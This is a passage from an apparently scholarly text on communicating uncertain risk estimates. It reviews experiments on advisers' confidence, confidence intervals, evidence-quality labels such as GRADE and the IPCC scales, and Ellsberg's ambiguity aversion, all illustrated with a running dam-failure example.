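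In the first of these experiments, everybody learned the correct weights. People rated an adviser who was sure and wrong as less credible than one who was unsure and wrong (2.23 against 2.84), but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far people moved their own guesses.

People who must judge the risk of a rare disaster are usually like those who received no information, because the forecasters have no long track record. Following the more confident adviser can be sensible in that case. Someone who gives his own ten-pound band a 30% chance of being right is telling listeners that it is probably wrong, so they have reason to shift their own estimates less. The result shows that people take stated confidence seriously, which leaves them vulnerable to advisers who exaggerate it.

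In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used a short test of whether people stop to question an intuitive but wrong answer. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless certainty seemed justified in the situation. They also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next. An agency that labels every estimate "high confidence" may therefore gain less credibility from that label than one that sometimes admits to knowing little.

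### Accuracy against informativeness

A wide range is more likely to contain the truth, but it gives the reader less information. Yaniv and Foster (1995) described this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* and examined it in three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. If people value both qualities, they may prefer a narrow estimate that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it.

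Suppose that a repair to the dam eventually costs £22 million. One engineer had forecast between £10 million and £40 million, and another between £18 million and £21 million. The first range contains the true cost and the second does not. But the second missed by only £1 million, and a manager drawing up a budget could have done more with it. One simple way to express the trade-off is as a penalty with two parts:

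penalty = |truth − midpoint| / width + *w* × ln(width).

The first part is the distance between the middle of the range and the true value, divided by the width of the range. The second part is *w* times the natural logarithm of the width, where *w* is the importance the reader gives to informativeness. With costs in millions, the wide forecast has a penalty of 3/30 + *w* × ln 30, or 0.10 + 3.40*w*. The narrow forecast has a penalty of 2.5/3 + *w* × ln 3, or 0.83 + 1.10*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.32. A manager with a higher *w* will prefer the narrow forecast, even though the true cost fell outside its range.

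People who give estimates face the same trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how precisely to answer questions and found that they often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little. Respondents could avoid the conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that ranges should be judged by what they communicate to the person who must use them, as well as by how often they contain the truth. Dorst and Mandelkern similarly argue in an online essay that a narrow guess need not be evidence of irrational overconfidence, since the speaker may have accepted a greater chance of error to say something useful.

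The conflict is greatest when a range has no central estimate. Engineers who report only "between 2% and 30%" gain accuracy but give readers no usable figure. If they write "10% (between 2% and 30%)", the reader gets both a precise figure and the limits. This may help explain why, in the British experiments, omitting the central estimate seemed to reduce trust more than adding a range around it did.

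### Hesitant advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser who says "I am not sure" and one who gives a range both admit uncertainty, but only the first sounds hesitant. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) varied the adviser's confidence and the certainty of the advice separately in 11 studies with 4,806 people. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives some of the wordings. A confident adviser said that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, while a hesitant one began with "I am not sure, but I think". The advice was either a flat prediction like this or an uncertain one, such as giving the Cubs a 57% chance, calling them "more likely" to win, or forecasting that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points.

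Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. Hesitation greatly lowered these ratings. Uncertainty in the advice did not lower them, and sometimes raised them, except that people disliked hearing "probably" from an otherwise confident adviser. When participants had to choose between two advisers, more of them chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

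An adviser can therefore sound confident while giving a 57% chance. This suggests that the engineers should state "10% (between 2% and 30%)" as their finding, without apologizing for it.

Participants did not rate the basketball range lower, even though it had no central figure, but British readers trusted a fall in unemployment "by between 17,000 and 215,000" less than a single number. The difference in width may explain this, since the basketball range extends about 5% either side of its midpoint and the unemployment range about 85%. Sports fans also know that nobody can predict a score exactly, while newspaper readers may expect a statistics office to know how many people are out of work.

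### Twelve tests of use

Most of the 2018 studies relied on ratings. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured what people did with the advice, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants in the United States.

Participants first made their own forecasts, then saw those of a statistical model or a human adviser. Half of them, or two-thirds in the last study, saw a confidence interval as well as the best guess. In a typical American football study, everyone read that the model's best prediction was 45 total points, and some also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose which forecast to submit, or revised their own, and earned more money if their final forecast was accurate. The figures below are the percentages of participants who chose the adviser's forecast, except in the two rows that give weight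 of advice.

| Forecast | People | Best guess only | With interval | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball scores | 381 | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| Basketball scores | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| Basketball scores, one choice for all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Baseball hits | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| Baseball hits | 1,222 | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| Baseball hits, random advice | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
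| Baseball hits, good or random advice | 1,205 | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
| Football scores | 1,156 | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| Football scores | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| Football scores, weight of advice | 1,166 | 0.30 | 0.32 | No |
| COVID-19 deaths, weight of advice | 3,622 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Other people's survey answers | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) | Yes |

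Adding an interval increased use of the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. If intervals made no difference, at least 11 of 12 studies would show an increase only about three times in a thousand. However, the typical increase was only about 3 percentage points. These results are good evidence that a range doesn't make people ignore an estimate, but weaker evidence for adding one to persuade them.

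The first baseball study was the exception. The estimated effect of the interval was a fall of 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 5 to a gain of about 2.5, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Participants had received no guidance on how many hits a game usually produces, and Gaertig and Simmons excluded 14% of them for making extreme predictions. Those who remained chose the model half the time even without an interval, more than in any other study. People who have little idea of the answer may rely on advice whatever its format.

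An interval made people follow advice more even when the advice was bad. In one baseball study, the human adviser's best guesses were random numbers and participants' own forecasts were more accurate, but participants chose the adviser's forecasts more often when they came with an interval (35.4%, against 31.1% without one). Another study gave some people good advice and others random advice, and the interval's effect did not differ detectably between the two groups. Showing people how the adviser had performed in earlier games did not change the interval's effect either.

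### When the reader's own guess lies inside the range

The COVID-19 study comes closest to a public risk estimate. On 10 July 2020, Gaertig and Simmons told participants that 133,290 people in the United States had died of the disease, and asked how many would have died by 1 August. Each participant then saw the forecast of one of 16 epidemic models. One model's best prediction was 146,000, and some of the people who saw it were also told there was a 95% chance that the number would be between 140,000 and 158,000. The actual number was 152,870.

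Adding an interval to the advice raised the average weight people gave it from 0.48 to 0.52, a standardised difference of about 0.1. Supporters of Joe Biden gave the models more weight than supporters of Donald Trump did, but the interval's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups.

This average combines two opposite reactions. Seeing the model's interval raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 among the roughly three-quarters of participants whose initial guess fell outside it, but lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 among those whose guess fell inside. Both differences were statistically significant.

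The reactions make sense if people use a range to check their own answer. Someone who guessed 200,000 learns that her figure is very unlikely under the model, which gives her a new reason to revise it. At a weight of 0.49 she would move to about 173,500, and at 0.56 to about 169,800. A guess of 150,000 is compatible with the model, so the range partly supports it and gives the person who made it less reason to change it.

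A wide range would contain more people's first guesses, so it might make readers less likely to adopt the best estimate. If the effects in the COVID-19 study stayed the same, the average effect would turn negative once about 54% of first guesses lay inside the interval. This may not be a general rule. In the sports studies, between 70% and 95% of first guesses lay inside the interval, and in most of them people with such guesses were still slightly more likely to follow advice that included an interval. The effect was generally larger for people whose guesses lay outside.

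Gaertig and Simmons also have some evidence that an interval makes advice seem better. In the survey study, people rated the adviser's forecasts as more accurate with a 75% or 95% interval (5.67 and 5.77 out of 9) than without one (5.37), while their ratings of their own forecasts did not change. When Gaertig and Simmons adjusted for perceptions of the adviser, the interval's effect on how much people used the advice fell from 5.9 points to 2.1. This is consistent with perceived accuracy being part of the reason for the extra use, but it does not prove the cause, and adjusting for both kinds of rating would not prove it either.

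### How far the findings conflict

Distinguishing a hesitant adviser from uncertain advice resolves some but not all of the conflict with the confidence heuristic. In Price and Stone's study, both advisers gave probabilities without apologising for them, and students still preferred the more extreme forecasts.

The experiments also differ in what they compare. Price and Stone, and Sah and colleagues, compared an adviser who claims to be very sure with one who claims to be less sure. Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 studies compared forecasts that included an interval with forecasts that did not. A forecast of 45 points with no interval does not show how large the error might be, so readers must guess. If they imagine a larger error than the interval allows, the interval gives them good reason to rely on the forecast more. People could therefore respond well to an interval and still prefer a more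 confident adviser to a less confident one.

The survey study compared 75% and 95% intervals and found no difference in how much people used the advice. However, both intervals expressed the same uncertainty. For a best guess of 56 people out of 100, the 75% interval ran from 50 to 62 and the 95% interval from 46 to 66. Both follow from the ordinary margin of error for a sample of 100, and the second is wider only because it must contain the answer more often. The study therefore shows that people did not use advice less when the same uncertainty was expressed as a wider interval, but it does not show that they tolerate greater uncertainty. An experiment to show that would have to widen the range while keeping the confidence level fixed.

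In a 2023 talk, Rude and Eitan asked whether the kind of uncertainty people perceive could explain why the two bodies of work conflict. Listeners might accept a range for a football score, which depends on chance, but expect an expert to know a fact that somebody could look up. The survey study is evidence against a simple version of this idea. Its participants estimated answers that 100 people had already given, such as how many preferred politics to sports, yet adding an interval increased use of the advice by about 6 points, twice the typical gain.

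The intervals used in the twelve studies limit what the results can show about the dam. Gaertig and Simmons took them from past results, betting odds, epidemic models or a pilot survey, and presented each with a best guess. The intervals were also moderate: the football range extended a third above and below the best guess, and the COVID-19 example only 8% above and 4% below. The dam estimate, "10% (between 2% and 30%)", has an upper limit three times the central estimate, and that limit may rest on the engineers' judgement rather than on a set of past errors. Gaertig and Simmons limit their conclusion to reasonably sized intervals, and caution that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions.

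Participants also had to give their own number before they saw the advice, and only accuracy earned them a bonus. Someone reading a risk assessment may have no number in mind and may have reasons to prefer one conclusion. Such a reader may never compare the advice with a number of their own, and that comparison drove much of the effect.

### Whether people pass uncertain findings on

An estimate can influence only people who see it. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score the uncertainty of about 2.2 million tweets on research findings. Among tweets by the same person, a tweet one standard deviation more uncertain received about 4% fewer retweets, after controlling for features such as length and emotional language. People whose tweets were on average one standard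 deviation more uncertain than other people's received about 10% fewer retweets.

The comparison of tweets by the same person is more convincing because it rules out stable differences between users, such as profession. But it can't show that the wording was responsible. Researchers hedge weak findings more than strong ones, and readers may pass over a weak finding because it is less interesting.

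Stavrova and colleagues ran an experiment with 292 people. They had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of each of ten tweets. Each participant read five certain and five uncertain tweets, each about a different finding. People were less willing to share the uncertain versions (*d* = 0.22) and trusted them less (*d* = 0.39). Participants also expected their followers to find the uncertain versions less useful and less interesting, and these lower expectations were associated with less willingness to share.

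The certain versions often exaggerated. One original tweet reported that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. In the certain version, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that it "significantly enhances" absorption, and in the uncertain version it "might potentially enhance" it. The difference in sharing could therefore reflect a penalty for hedging, a reward for exaggeration, or both. The experiment also measured only what people said they would share, and its uncertain tweets used hedging words instead of numerical limits. It gives engineers a reason to avoid stacking hedges such as "might potentially", but it does not show that "10% (between 2% and 30%)" would be shared less than "10%".

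## What a statement of low confidence does

Instead of giving a range, the engineers who inspected the dam could write "10%, low confidence". The label describes how good the evidence is rather than how far off the figure may be, so low confidence doesn't always go with a wide range. If an instrument inside the dam gives very consistent readings but nobody has checked that it works, the engineers might report a narrow range with low confidence.

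Stating a level of confidence is also different from sounding hesitant, which made advisers seem less competent in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments. An agency can rate evidence as weak without sounding unsure.

### Two systems in use

Medical reviewers who use GRADE rate the evidence behind an estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the grade for problems such as biased methods or conflicting results, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. They can also lower it for a wide confidence interval, so the label partly reflects direct uncertainty. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) cite a common definition of evidence quality in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*: the extent to which confidence in an estimate is adequate to support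 recommendations. By that definition, a low grade is a warning about acting on the estimate.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very unlikely" means 0–10% and "virtually certain" means 99–100%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high", and authors choose a level based on how robust the evidence is and how much scientists agree.

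The panel's 2010 guidance limits how authors combine the confidence and likelihood scales, as Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) show in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*. When authors can give a probability, their confidence in it should be "high" or "very high", and they need not state that confidence. When they can give a range but no probability for it, they should state only their confidence. If they barely understand the process, they should give neither a probability nor a confidence level, and should describe the evidence and the level of agreement in words.

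Under these rules, a climate scientist would not write "10%, low confidence", because weak evidence would be a reason to leave out the 10%. That protects readers from a precise figure based on weak evidence, but someone deciding whether to repair a dam still needs a number. In practice, the reports are less strict. One report described it as "very unlikely", with "medium confidence", that average temperatures in 2016–2035 would exceed a certain level. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

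### Whether readers keep likelihood and confidence apart

Even IPCC authors, the people most likely to keep the likelihood and confidence scales apart, interpret likelihood terms differently depending on the stated confidence. In 2018 Kause and colleagues asked them what range of probabilities best matched "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence, and roughly 200 answered. Their ranges were about 3.4 percentage points wider with medium confidence, although the official definitions are the same at every confidence level. The share of ranges within the official limits fell from 50% with high confidence to 18% with medium confidence for "likely", and from 42% to 20% for "very unlikely".

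Medium confidence also moved both ends of the authors' ranges towards 50%, so "likely" came to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" something more probable. Readers who treated numbers in the same way would take "10%, low confidence" to mean a risk above 10%. This is only a possibility, because Kause and colleagues tested verbal terms and medium confidence, but their finding shows that a label can change the estimate readers take away as well as their trust in it.

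Some IPCC authors have told interviewers that they regard confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others treat confidence as a separate judgement about the probability. The public may confuse the two in the other direction, by reading statements of likelihood as information about confidence. Agreement among scientists belongs on the confidence scale, but *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports experiments on sea-level forecasts in which likelihood wording affected how much agreement people perceived. The experiments compared negative wordings such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability".

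Intelligence agencies also combine a probability phrase with a confidence level. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, gave participants such judgements about three overseas military operations. Printing the numerical range for each phrase helped them interpret the probability but not the confidence. Participants did not correctly account for the confidence level in the precision of their own estimates or in their decisions about the operations. In a third experiment, with 510 people, telling participants why the analyst was uncertain brought their approval of an operation more into line with the confidence level.

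### "Low", "high" and saying nothing

Schneider and colleagues ran three experiments between April and July 2020, with 6,489 UK adults in the final samples. All participants read the latest estimate of how many of every 100 people in the UK who tested positive for COVID-19 would die, which was 8 in the first experiment. Some read only the estimate, while others also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence, in some versions with a reason.

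Participants rated how accurate, reliable and trustworthy the figure was, and the researchers averaged these ratings to measure trust in the number. Participants also said how likely they were to base their own decisions on the figure and how far the government should do so, and the researchers averaged these answers to measure intended use. The table shows standardised differences from the group that read nothing about quality, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

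| Experiment | Statement about the evidence | Trust in the number | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncertain, because experts disagree | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| 1 | Uncertain, because data are lacking | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| 2 | Uncertain, could be high or low | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| 2 | Fairly certain, because experts agree | +0.24 | About 0 (n.s.) |
| 2 | Fairly certain, because there is much data | +0.13 (n.s.) | About 0 (n.s.) |
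| 3 | Low | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| 3 | Low, because experts disagree | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.16 (n.s.) |
| 3 | Low, because data are lacking | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) |
| 3 | Uncertain, could be high or low | −0.22 (n.s.) | −0.29 |
| 3 | High | +0.16 (n.s.) | About 0 (n.s.) |
| 3 | High, because experts agree | +0.18 (n.s.) | About 0 (n.s.) |

Every statement that cast doubt on the evidence lowered both trust and intended use. Several of the drops in the third experiment were not statistically significant, but that experiment had only about 300 people per group and the researchers corrected for 21 comparisons. Those drops were similar in size to the significant ones in the first experiment, so the results are consistent.

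Giving a reason for the low grade made no detectable difference, and neither did the choice of reason. An explanation did help in Duke's third experiment, but that experiment tested whether people's decisions matched the analyst's confidence, while Schneider and colleagues measured average trust and use. An explanation could help people interpret a label without changing how much they trust the number on average.

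The first experiment described the quality of the evidence as "uncertain" rather than "low". Schneider and colleagues compared the two words in the third experiment, and people reacted to them in much the same way. People also reacted about as strongly to "could be high or low" as to "low". This suggests that people respond mainly to the presence of doubt and less to how much there is. None of the experiments included an intermediate label such as GRADE's "moderate", so they cannot show whether readers would distinguish it from "low".

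Schneider and colleagues describe the reactions as asymmetric, because "low" reduced trust and use while "high" differed little from no statement. The evidence supports this much better for use than for trust. All four favourable statements left intended use almost unchanged, while the five that described the evidence as low or as uncertain for a stated reason reduced it by about 0.2 on average. But the favourable statements increased trust by about 0.18 on average, and the same five unfavourable ones reduced it by about 0.26.

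In the third experiment, trust fell after a plain "low" by 0.15 more than it rose after a plain "high". The standard error of that difference is about 0.14 by a rough calculation, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For intended use, the fall was larger than the rise by 0.28, about twice the standard error of that difference. A label of high quality probably raises trust a little, but it does not seem to make people use the number more.

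Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern in two earlier trials on eye protection against COVID-19. People who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less and rated eye protection as less effective. In one of the two trials, they were also less willing to wear it. Weak evidence is compatible with a large benefit or none, so these readers seem to have treated doubt about the evidence partly as evidence against eye protection.

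### What readers assume when nothing is said

If readers use an unlabelled number nearly as much as one labelled "high", they may be assuming that the evidence is good. Schneider and colleagues suggest this explanation and link it to work by Gilbert and colleagues, who argue that people automatically believe what they understand and question it only afterwards. Readers may also expect that nobody would publish a scientific-looking figure without decent evidence.

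That would also explain how people react when told that the quality of evidence "could be high or low". Strictly, such evidence is more promising than evidence known to be poor. But a reader who had assumed the evidence was good learns that it may not be, and may suspect that the writer had a reason for raising the matter.

People who saw no label may have assumed the evidence was good, or they may never have thought about evidence at all. The experiments don't show which, and Schneider and colleagues did not ask these people to guess the quality of the evidence. Asking would help separate the two explanations, but it would also make people think about quality.

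The assumption may also depend on the setting. The COVID-19 text named no source, and readers may be more suspicious of a figure from an organisation they distrust. Schneider and colleagues also point out that where evidence is usually graded, readers could take a missing grade as a warning. A doctor who regularly reads GRADE reviews might wonder why one estimate has no grade, but a newspaper reader probably wouldn't notice.

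Organisations that want to persuade therefore have a reason not to mention that their evidence is weak. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that communicators might feel justified in this when recommending a protective measure with little potential for harm, but argue that those who aim only to inform should disclose the limits of the evidence. For the dam, silence would be hard to defend, since residents who took the 10% for a well-tested figure could make expensive mistakes.

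### A range with something left outside it

Schneider and colleagues added their labels to a figure with no range. Howe and colleagues tested something closer to a full report of what the engineers know and don't know, in a 2013 climate experiment with a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Participants read that scientists expected sea levels to rise about 4 feet over the next 100 years. Some also read that the rise could be as much as 7 feet, and others that it could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7 feet.

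Half of the participants then read that stronger storms would push seawater further inland and worsen the damage in unpredictable ways. This amounted to admitting that scientists could not put limits on the full consequences.

Giving both a lower and an upper limit raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with giving only the best estimate, according to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). With the storm passage, the share was 4.9 points lower than with the best estimate alone. People who saw both limits also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem, according to Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*

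In *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, Giesbrecht reports that the storm passage lowered trust only when it followed a best estimate with both upper and lower limits. It had no effect after the best estimate alone or with only an upper limit. If the fall of 4.9 points refers to the version with both limits, adding the passage lowered trust by about 13 points.

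If the six groups were the same size, each had about 196 people, and a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The gain of 7.9 points and the loss of 4.9 points both fall within that margin, but the gap of about 13 points between them does not. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the storm passage reduced trust when added to the range than that the range alone increased it.

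One explanation is that readers who had just learned the limits then learned that the limits did not cover the damage, while readers who had seen only a best estimate had been given no limits. But the storm passage was also long and alarming, with surges of up to 20 feet flooding cities, and Howe and colleagues suspect that it drew attention to the worst case. A neutral sentence saying that the range leaves out some effects might do less harm, though they did not test one. For example, if the engineers' range of 2% to 30% excludes earthquakes, the engineers could say so when they give it.

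### Three meanings and three decisions

A decision-maker may also be unable to work out what to do from a label such as "low confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser show how an analyst could in principle measure each of the label's three meanings: unreliable evidence, a wide range of reasonable opinion and responsiveness to new information. They start from what they call second-order uncertainty, where the analyst judges how credible each possible estimate from 0% to 100% is.

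Reliability depends on how different the analyst's judgements would be if the analyst had started with no opinion. The range of reasonable opinion is how widely credible estimates vary. Responsiveness is how much the analyst's estimate might change by some future date, given the time and money available for further study.

A statement of low confidence can mean that the evidence is weak, that reasonable people could disagree about the estimate, or that further study might change it. One of these can be true without the others. A doctor may be sure that a patient does not have a disease simply because the disease is rare. The range of reasonable opinion is then narrow, although the doctor has no evidence about this patient. An estimate of the chance that the United States and China will go to war by 2030 is speculative and open to dispute, but further study might do little to change it. An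 analyst could describe that estimate as low confidence in the first two senses and high confidence in the third.

The difference can change what the dam's owner should do. Suppose again that a repair costs £12 million and prevents a failure that would cost £100 million. If the chance of failure is 10%, the expected loss is £10 million, which is less than the cost of the repair, so the owner should not make it. Now suppose the engineers add that they have low confidence in the 10% estimate.

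If the engineers say "low confidence" to mean that the evidence is unreliable, the 10% may come from the general record of old dams. If they agree on that figure and no inspection could improve it, the expected loss is still £10 million and the owner should still not repair the dam. The label could matter for a different decision. Officials might refuse to force a village below the dam to move if they had no evidence about this particular dam.

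If "low confidence" means that reasonable people disagree, three equally credible engineers may have given 2%, 10% and 30%, and the report may have used the middle figure instead of the 14% average. Using the average, the expected loss is £14 million, and the owner should repair the dam.

If they mean that the estimate is likely to change, the owner should consider paying for a survey before deciding. In the earlier example, where the chance could turn out to be 2% or 20%, a survey was worth up to £4 million. Waiting for the results makes sense if the dam is unlikely to fail before they arrive.

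When officials first told President Obama in autumn 2010 that Osama bin Laden might be in a compound in Abbottabad, he asked them to collect more information. By the following spring they had run out of useful ways to do so, and waiting increased the risk that the people in the compound would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the only major element of uncertainty that had changed was responsiveness, meaning how much new information could shift the estimate, and that this change was decisive.

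President Bush's analysts were more certain about the Syrian reactor than Obama's were about Abbottabad, and they had more reliable evidence and agreed more with one another. But the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and intelligence officials could still learn more. Bush decided not to strike partly because of the value of waiting and partly because of his rule about imminent threats. A single scale of confidence would have ranked the Syrian evidence above the Abbottabad evidence without explaining why Obama acted and Bush did not.

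### An experiment with national security professionals

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people who make such decisions respond to all three meanings. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 people at the National War College in Washington, which trains mid-career military officers and civilian officials. The response rate was 88%. About a third of the participants were civilians and 12% were officers from other countries.

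Friedman and Zeckhauser had each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel to stop a reported terrorist plot. In the hostage case, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. They also said whether they had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly or minimally, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The researchers randomly varied each of these statements.

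Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether decision-makers should approve the action and whether they should gather more information first. They also rated whether acting would be ethically problematic and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

The probability and all three kinds of confidence each had a significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. Support for the action rose with a higher probability, less disagreement and a smaller chance of change. It also rose with more reliable evidence, but that effect just missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The reliability of the evidence had its greatest effect on whether participants thought they could defend the decision in public, which fits the idea that officials need evidence to justify causing harm.

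The prospect of change had at least twice as much effect on willingness to wait as on any other rating. Average support for gathering more information looked like this:

| Analysts' views | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Little disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When the assessment could change, participants wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it was unlikely to change, disagreement raised support for waiting by 0.70 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Waiting is harder to justify in that case, since further investigation would probably not settle the dispute. Participants may have hoped that the analysts could resolve their differences by talking, or been reluctant to act without agreement.

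The experiment shows that professionals can use information about confidence sensibly when somebody spells it out, but not that they would infer the same distinctions from the words "low confidence". Every version contained all three statements, so the experiment could not show how professionals react when analysts say nothing about the quality of their evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser also acknowledge that rating a short scenario does not reproduce the pressures of a real decision.

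They also tested whether untrained people could produce such assessments. A thousand online participants each answered ten questions about political events, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, and rated their confidence in each of the three senses on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in 25% of cases the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart. The differences followed consistent patterns across questions, which suggests they weren't just random noise. An agency could therefore ask its experts for three short statements instead of one label.

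### Bias or intended effect

People who publish a "low confidence" label usually want readers to rely on the number less. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024) argue that planners should act on claims about climate change only once the evidence passes a threshold of confidence, because acting too soon on new results can lead to poor adaptation and later reversals. On this view, the fall in trust and use that Schneider and colleagues found is a sign that the label works. If readers mistakenly assume that unlabelled numbers rest on good evidence, a label corrects that mistake.

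The experiments can't show whether the correction is the right size. To judge that, researchers would need to know how reliable the fatality estimate was and what other information participants had. Someone with good information should give a poorly supported estimate little weight, but it may still be the best figure available to someone with no other information.

Relying less on an estimate can also leave someone more worried about the risk. The resident who moved halfway from her own 20% to the engineers' 10% settled on 15%. If she learns that their evidence is weak and moves only half as far, she settles on 17.5% and has more reason to buy flood insurance.

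She would clearly be wrong to discard the 10% and behave as though the dam were safe. Schneider and colleagues asked about basing decisions on the figure, so their results cannot show whether people made this error or sensibly returned to their own estimates. The eye-protection trials give some reason for concern, because people in them took weak evidence for a benefit as a sign that the benefit was small. If people treat weak evidence for a danger the same way, a label meant to warn them that a number is uncertain could make them less careful about the danger.

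## Ambiguity aversion and decisions about imprecise risks

Economists usually expect a vague probability to make people more careful about a danger. They base this on ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Ellsberg (1961) made the idea famous in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* with a choice between two urns.

### Two urns

Ellsberg asked people which of two urns they would draw from if a red ball won them $100. One urn held 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. The other held 50 red and 50 black. Most people chose the urn with known proportions. When he offered the same prize for a black ball, most chose that urn again.

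Either choice makes sense by itself. Someone who picks the known urn when red wins may suspect that the unknown urn holds fewer than 50 red balls. But then it must hold more than 50 black balls, so she should switch to it when black wins. Let *r* be the probability she gives to drawing red from the unknown urn. Choosing the known urn for red implies that *r* is less than ½, while choosing it for black implies that 1 − *r* is less than ½, and no value of *r* satisfies both conditions.

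A minority preferred the unknown urn both times, and no single probability fits that pattern either. Ellsberg considered these people as reasonable as the majority. He put his questions to colleagues and seminar audiences to learn whether people who understood the standard theory would stand by choices that broke its rules. Several did, including Leonard Savage, the statistician who had written the rules. According to Ellsberg, such people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they do not expect it.

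Someone who can choose her colour has an easy way to remove the ambiguity. She tosses a coin, then bets on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Her chance of winning from the unknown urn is

½ × *r* + ½ × (1 − *r*) = ½,

whatever the urn contains. A resident below a dam can't do this, because she loses if the dam fails and has no way to take the other side.

Suspicion may also explain some of the preference for the known urn. Whoever filled the unknown urn may know what is in it, and people have good reason not to bet against somebody better informed. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen removed this difference in knowledge but kept the ambiguity, and participants then preferred the ambiguous bet. The usual urn experiments may therefore overestimate how much people dislike a probability that nobody knows. Residents might still be suspicious if they thought the dam's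 owner was hiding an inspection report.

### A weight on each end of the range

A simple model can describe these choices. Suppose the engineers report only that the dam's chance of failing is between 2% and 20%, and that a reader acts on a single figure in that range:

*p* = *a* × high + (1 − *a*) × low.

Here *a* is the weight she gives to the high end. With *a* = 0.6, she acts on

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%.

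Suppose a reader is told that a risk of harm is between 2% and 20%, and she acts on a weighted average of the two ends, with weight *a* on the higher one. She acts on 7.4% if *a* = 0.3, 11% if *a* = 0.5, and 12.8% if *a* = 0.6. If the two ends are equally plausible, the expected value is 11%, so a reader who acts on 11% is ambiguity neutral, one who acts on 12.8% is ambiguity averse, and one who acts on 7.4% is ambiguity seeking.

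The model also fits people's choices between the urns. The share of winning balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 0% to 100%. Someone who gives the high end a weight of 0.4 will treat her chance of winning as 40% whether the winning color is red or black, so she prefers the known urn both times. Her two figures add up to 80%, so they can't come from a single set of probabilities. An ambiguity-averse person gives the high end a weight below 0.5 when the range is for the chance of a prize, because the low end is worse, and above 0.5 when it is for the chance of a harm, because the high end is worse.

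A weight above 0.5 does not prove that someone dislikes ambiguity. She may simply believe that engineers tend to understate dangers, in which case 12.8% is her honest estimate. The model also ignores any central estimate. Ellsberg's own rule used one, by combining the best estimate with the worst case. Applied to "10% (between 2% and 30%)", with three-quarters of the weight on the best estimate, it gives

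0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%.

That is almost the same as the 14% a neutral reader could get by averaging the three figures. When the range is lopsided, researchers can't easily tell an ambiguity-averse reader from one who is averaging correctly. The clearest tests use ranges that are symmetrical around a known middle.

### Refusing a bet and ignoring a danger

Ambiguity aversion should lead people to take more precautions against a possible loss, rather than disregard it because experts can only state the risk as a range. Someone facing the urns can avoid the ambiguity by refusing the unknown one, but the resident below the dam is already exposed to an unknown probability. She remains exposed if she ignores it, so she has to do something to escape it, such as moving away or paying for repairs.

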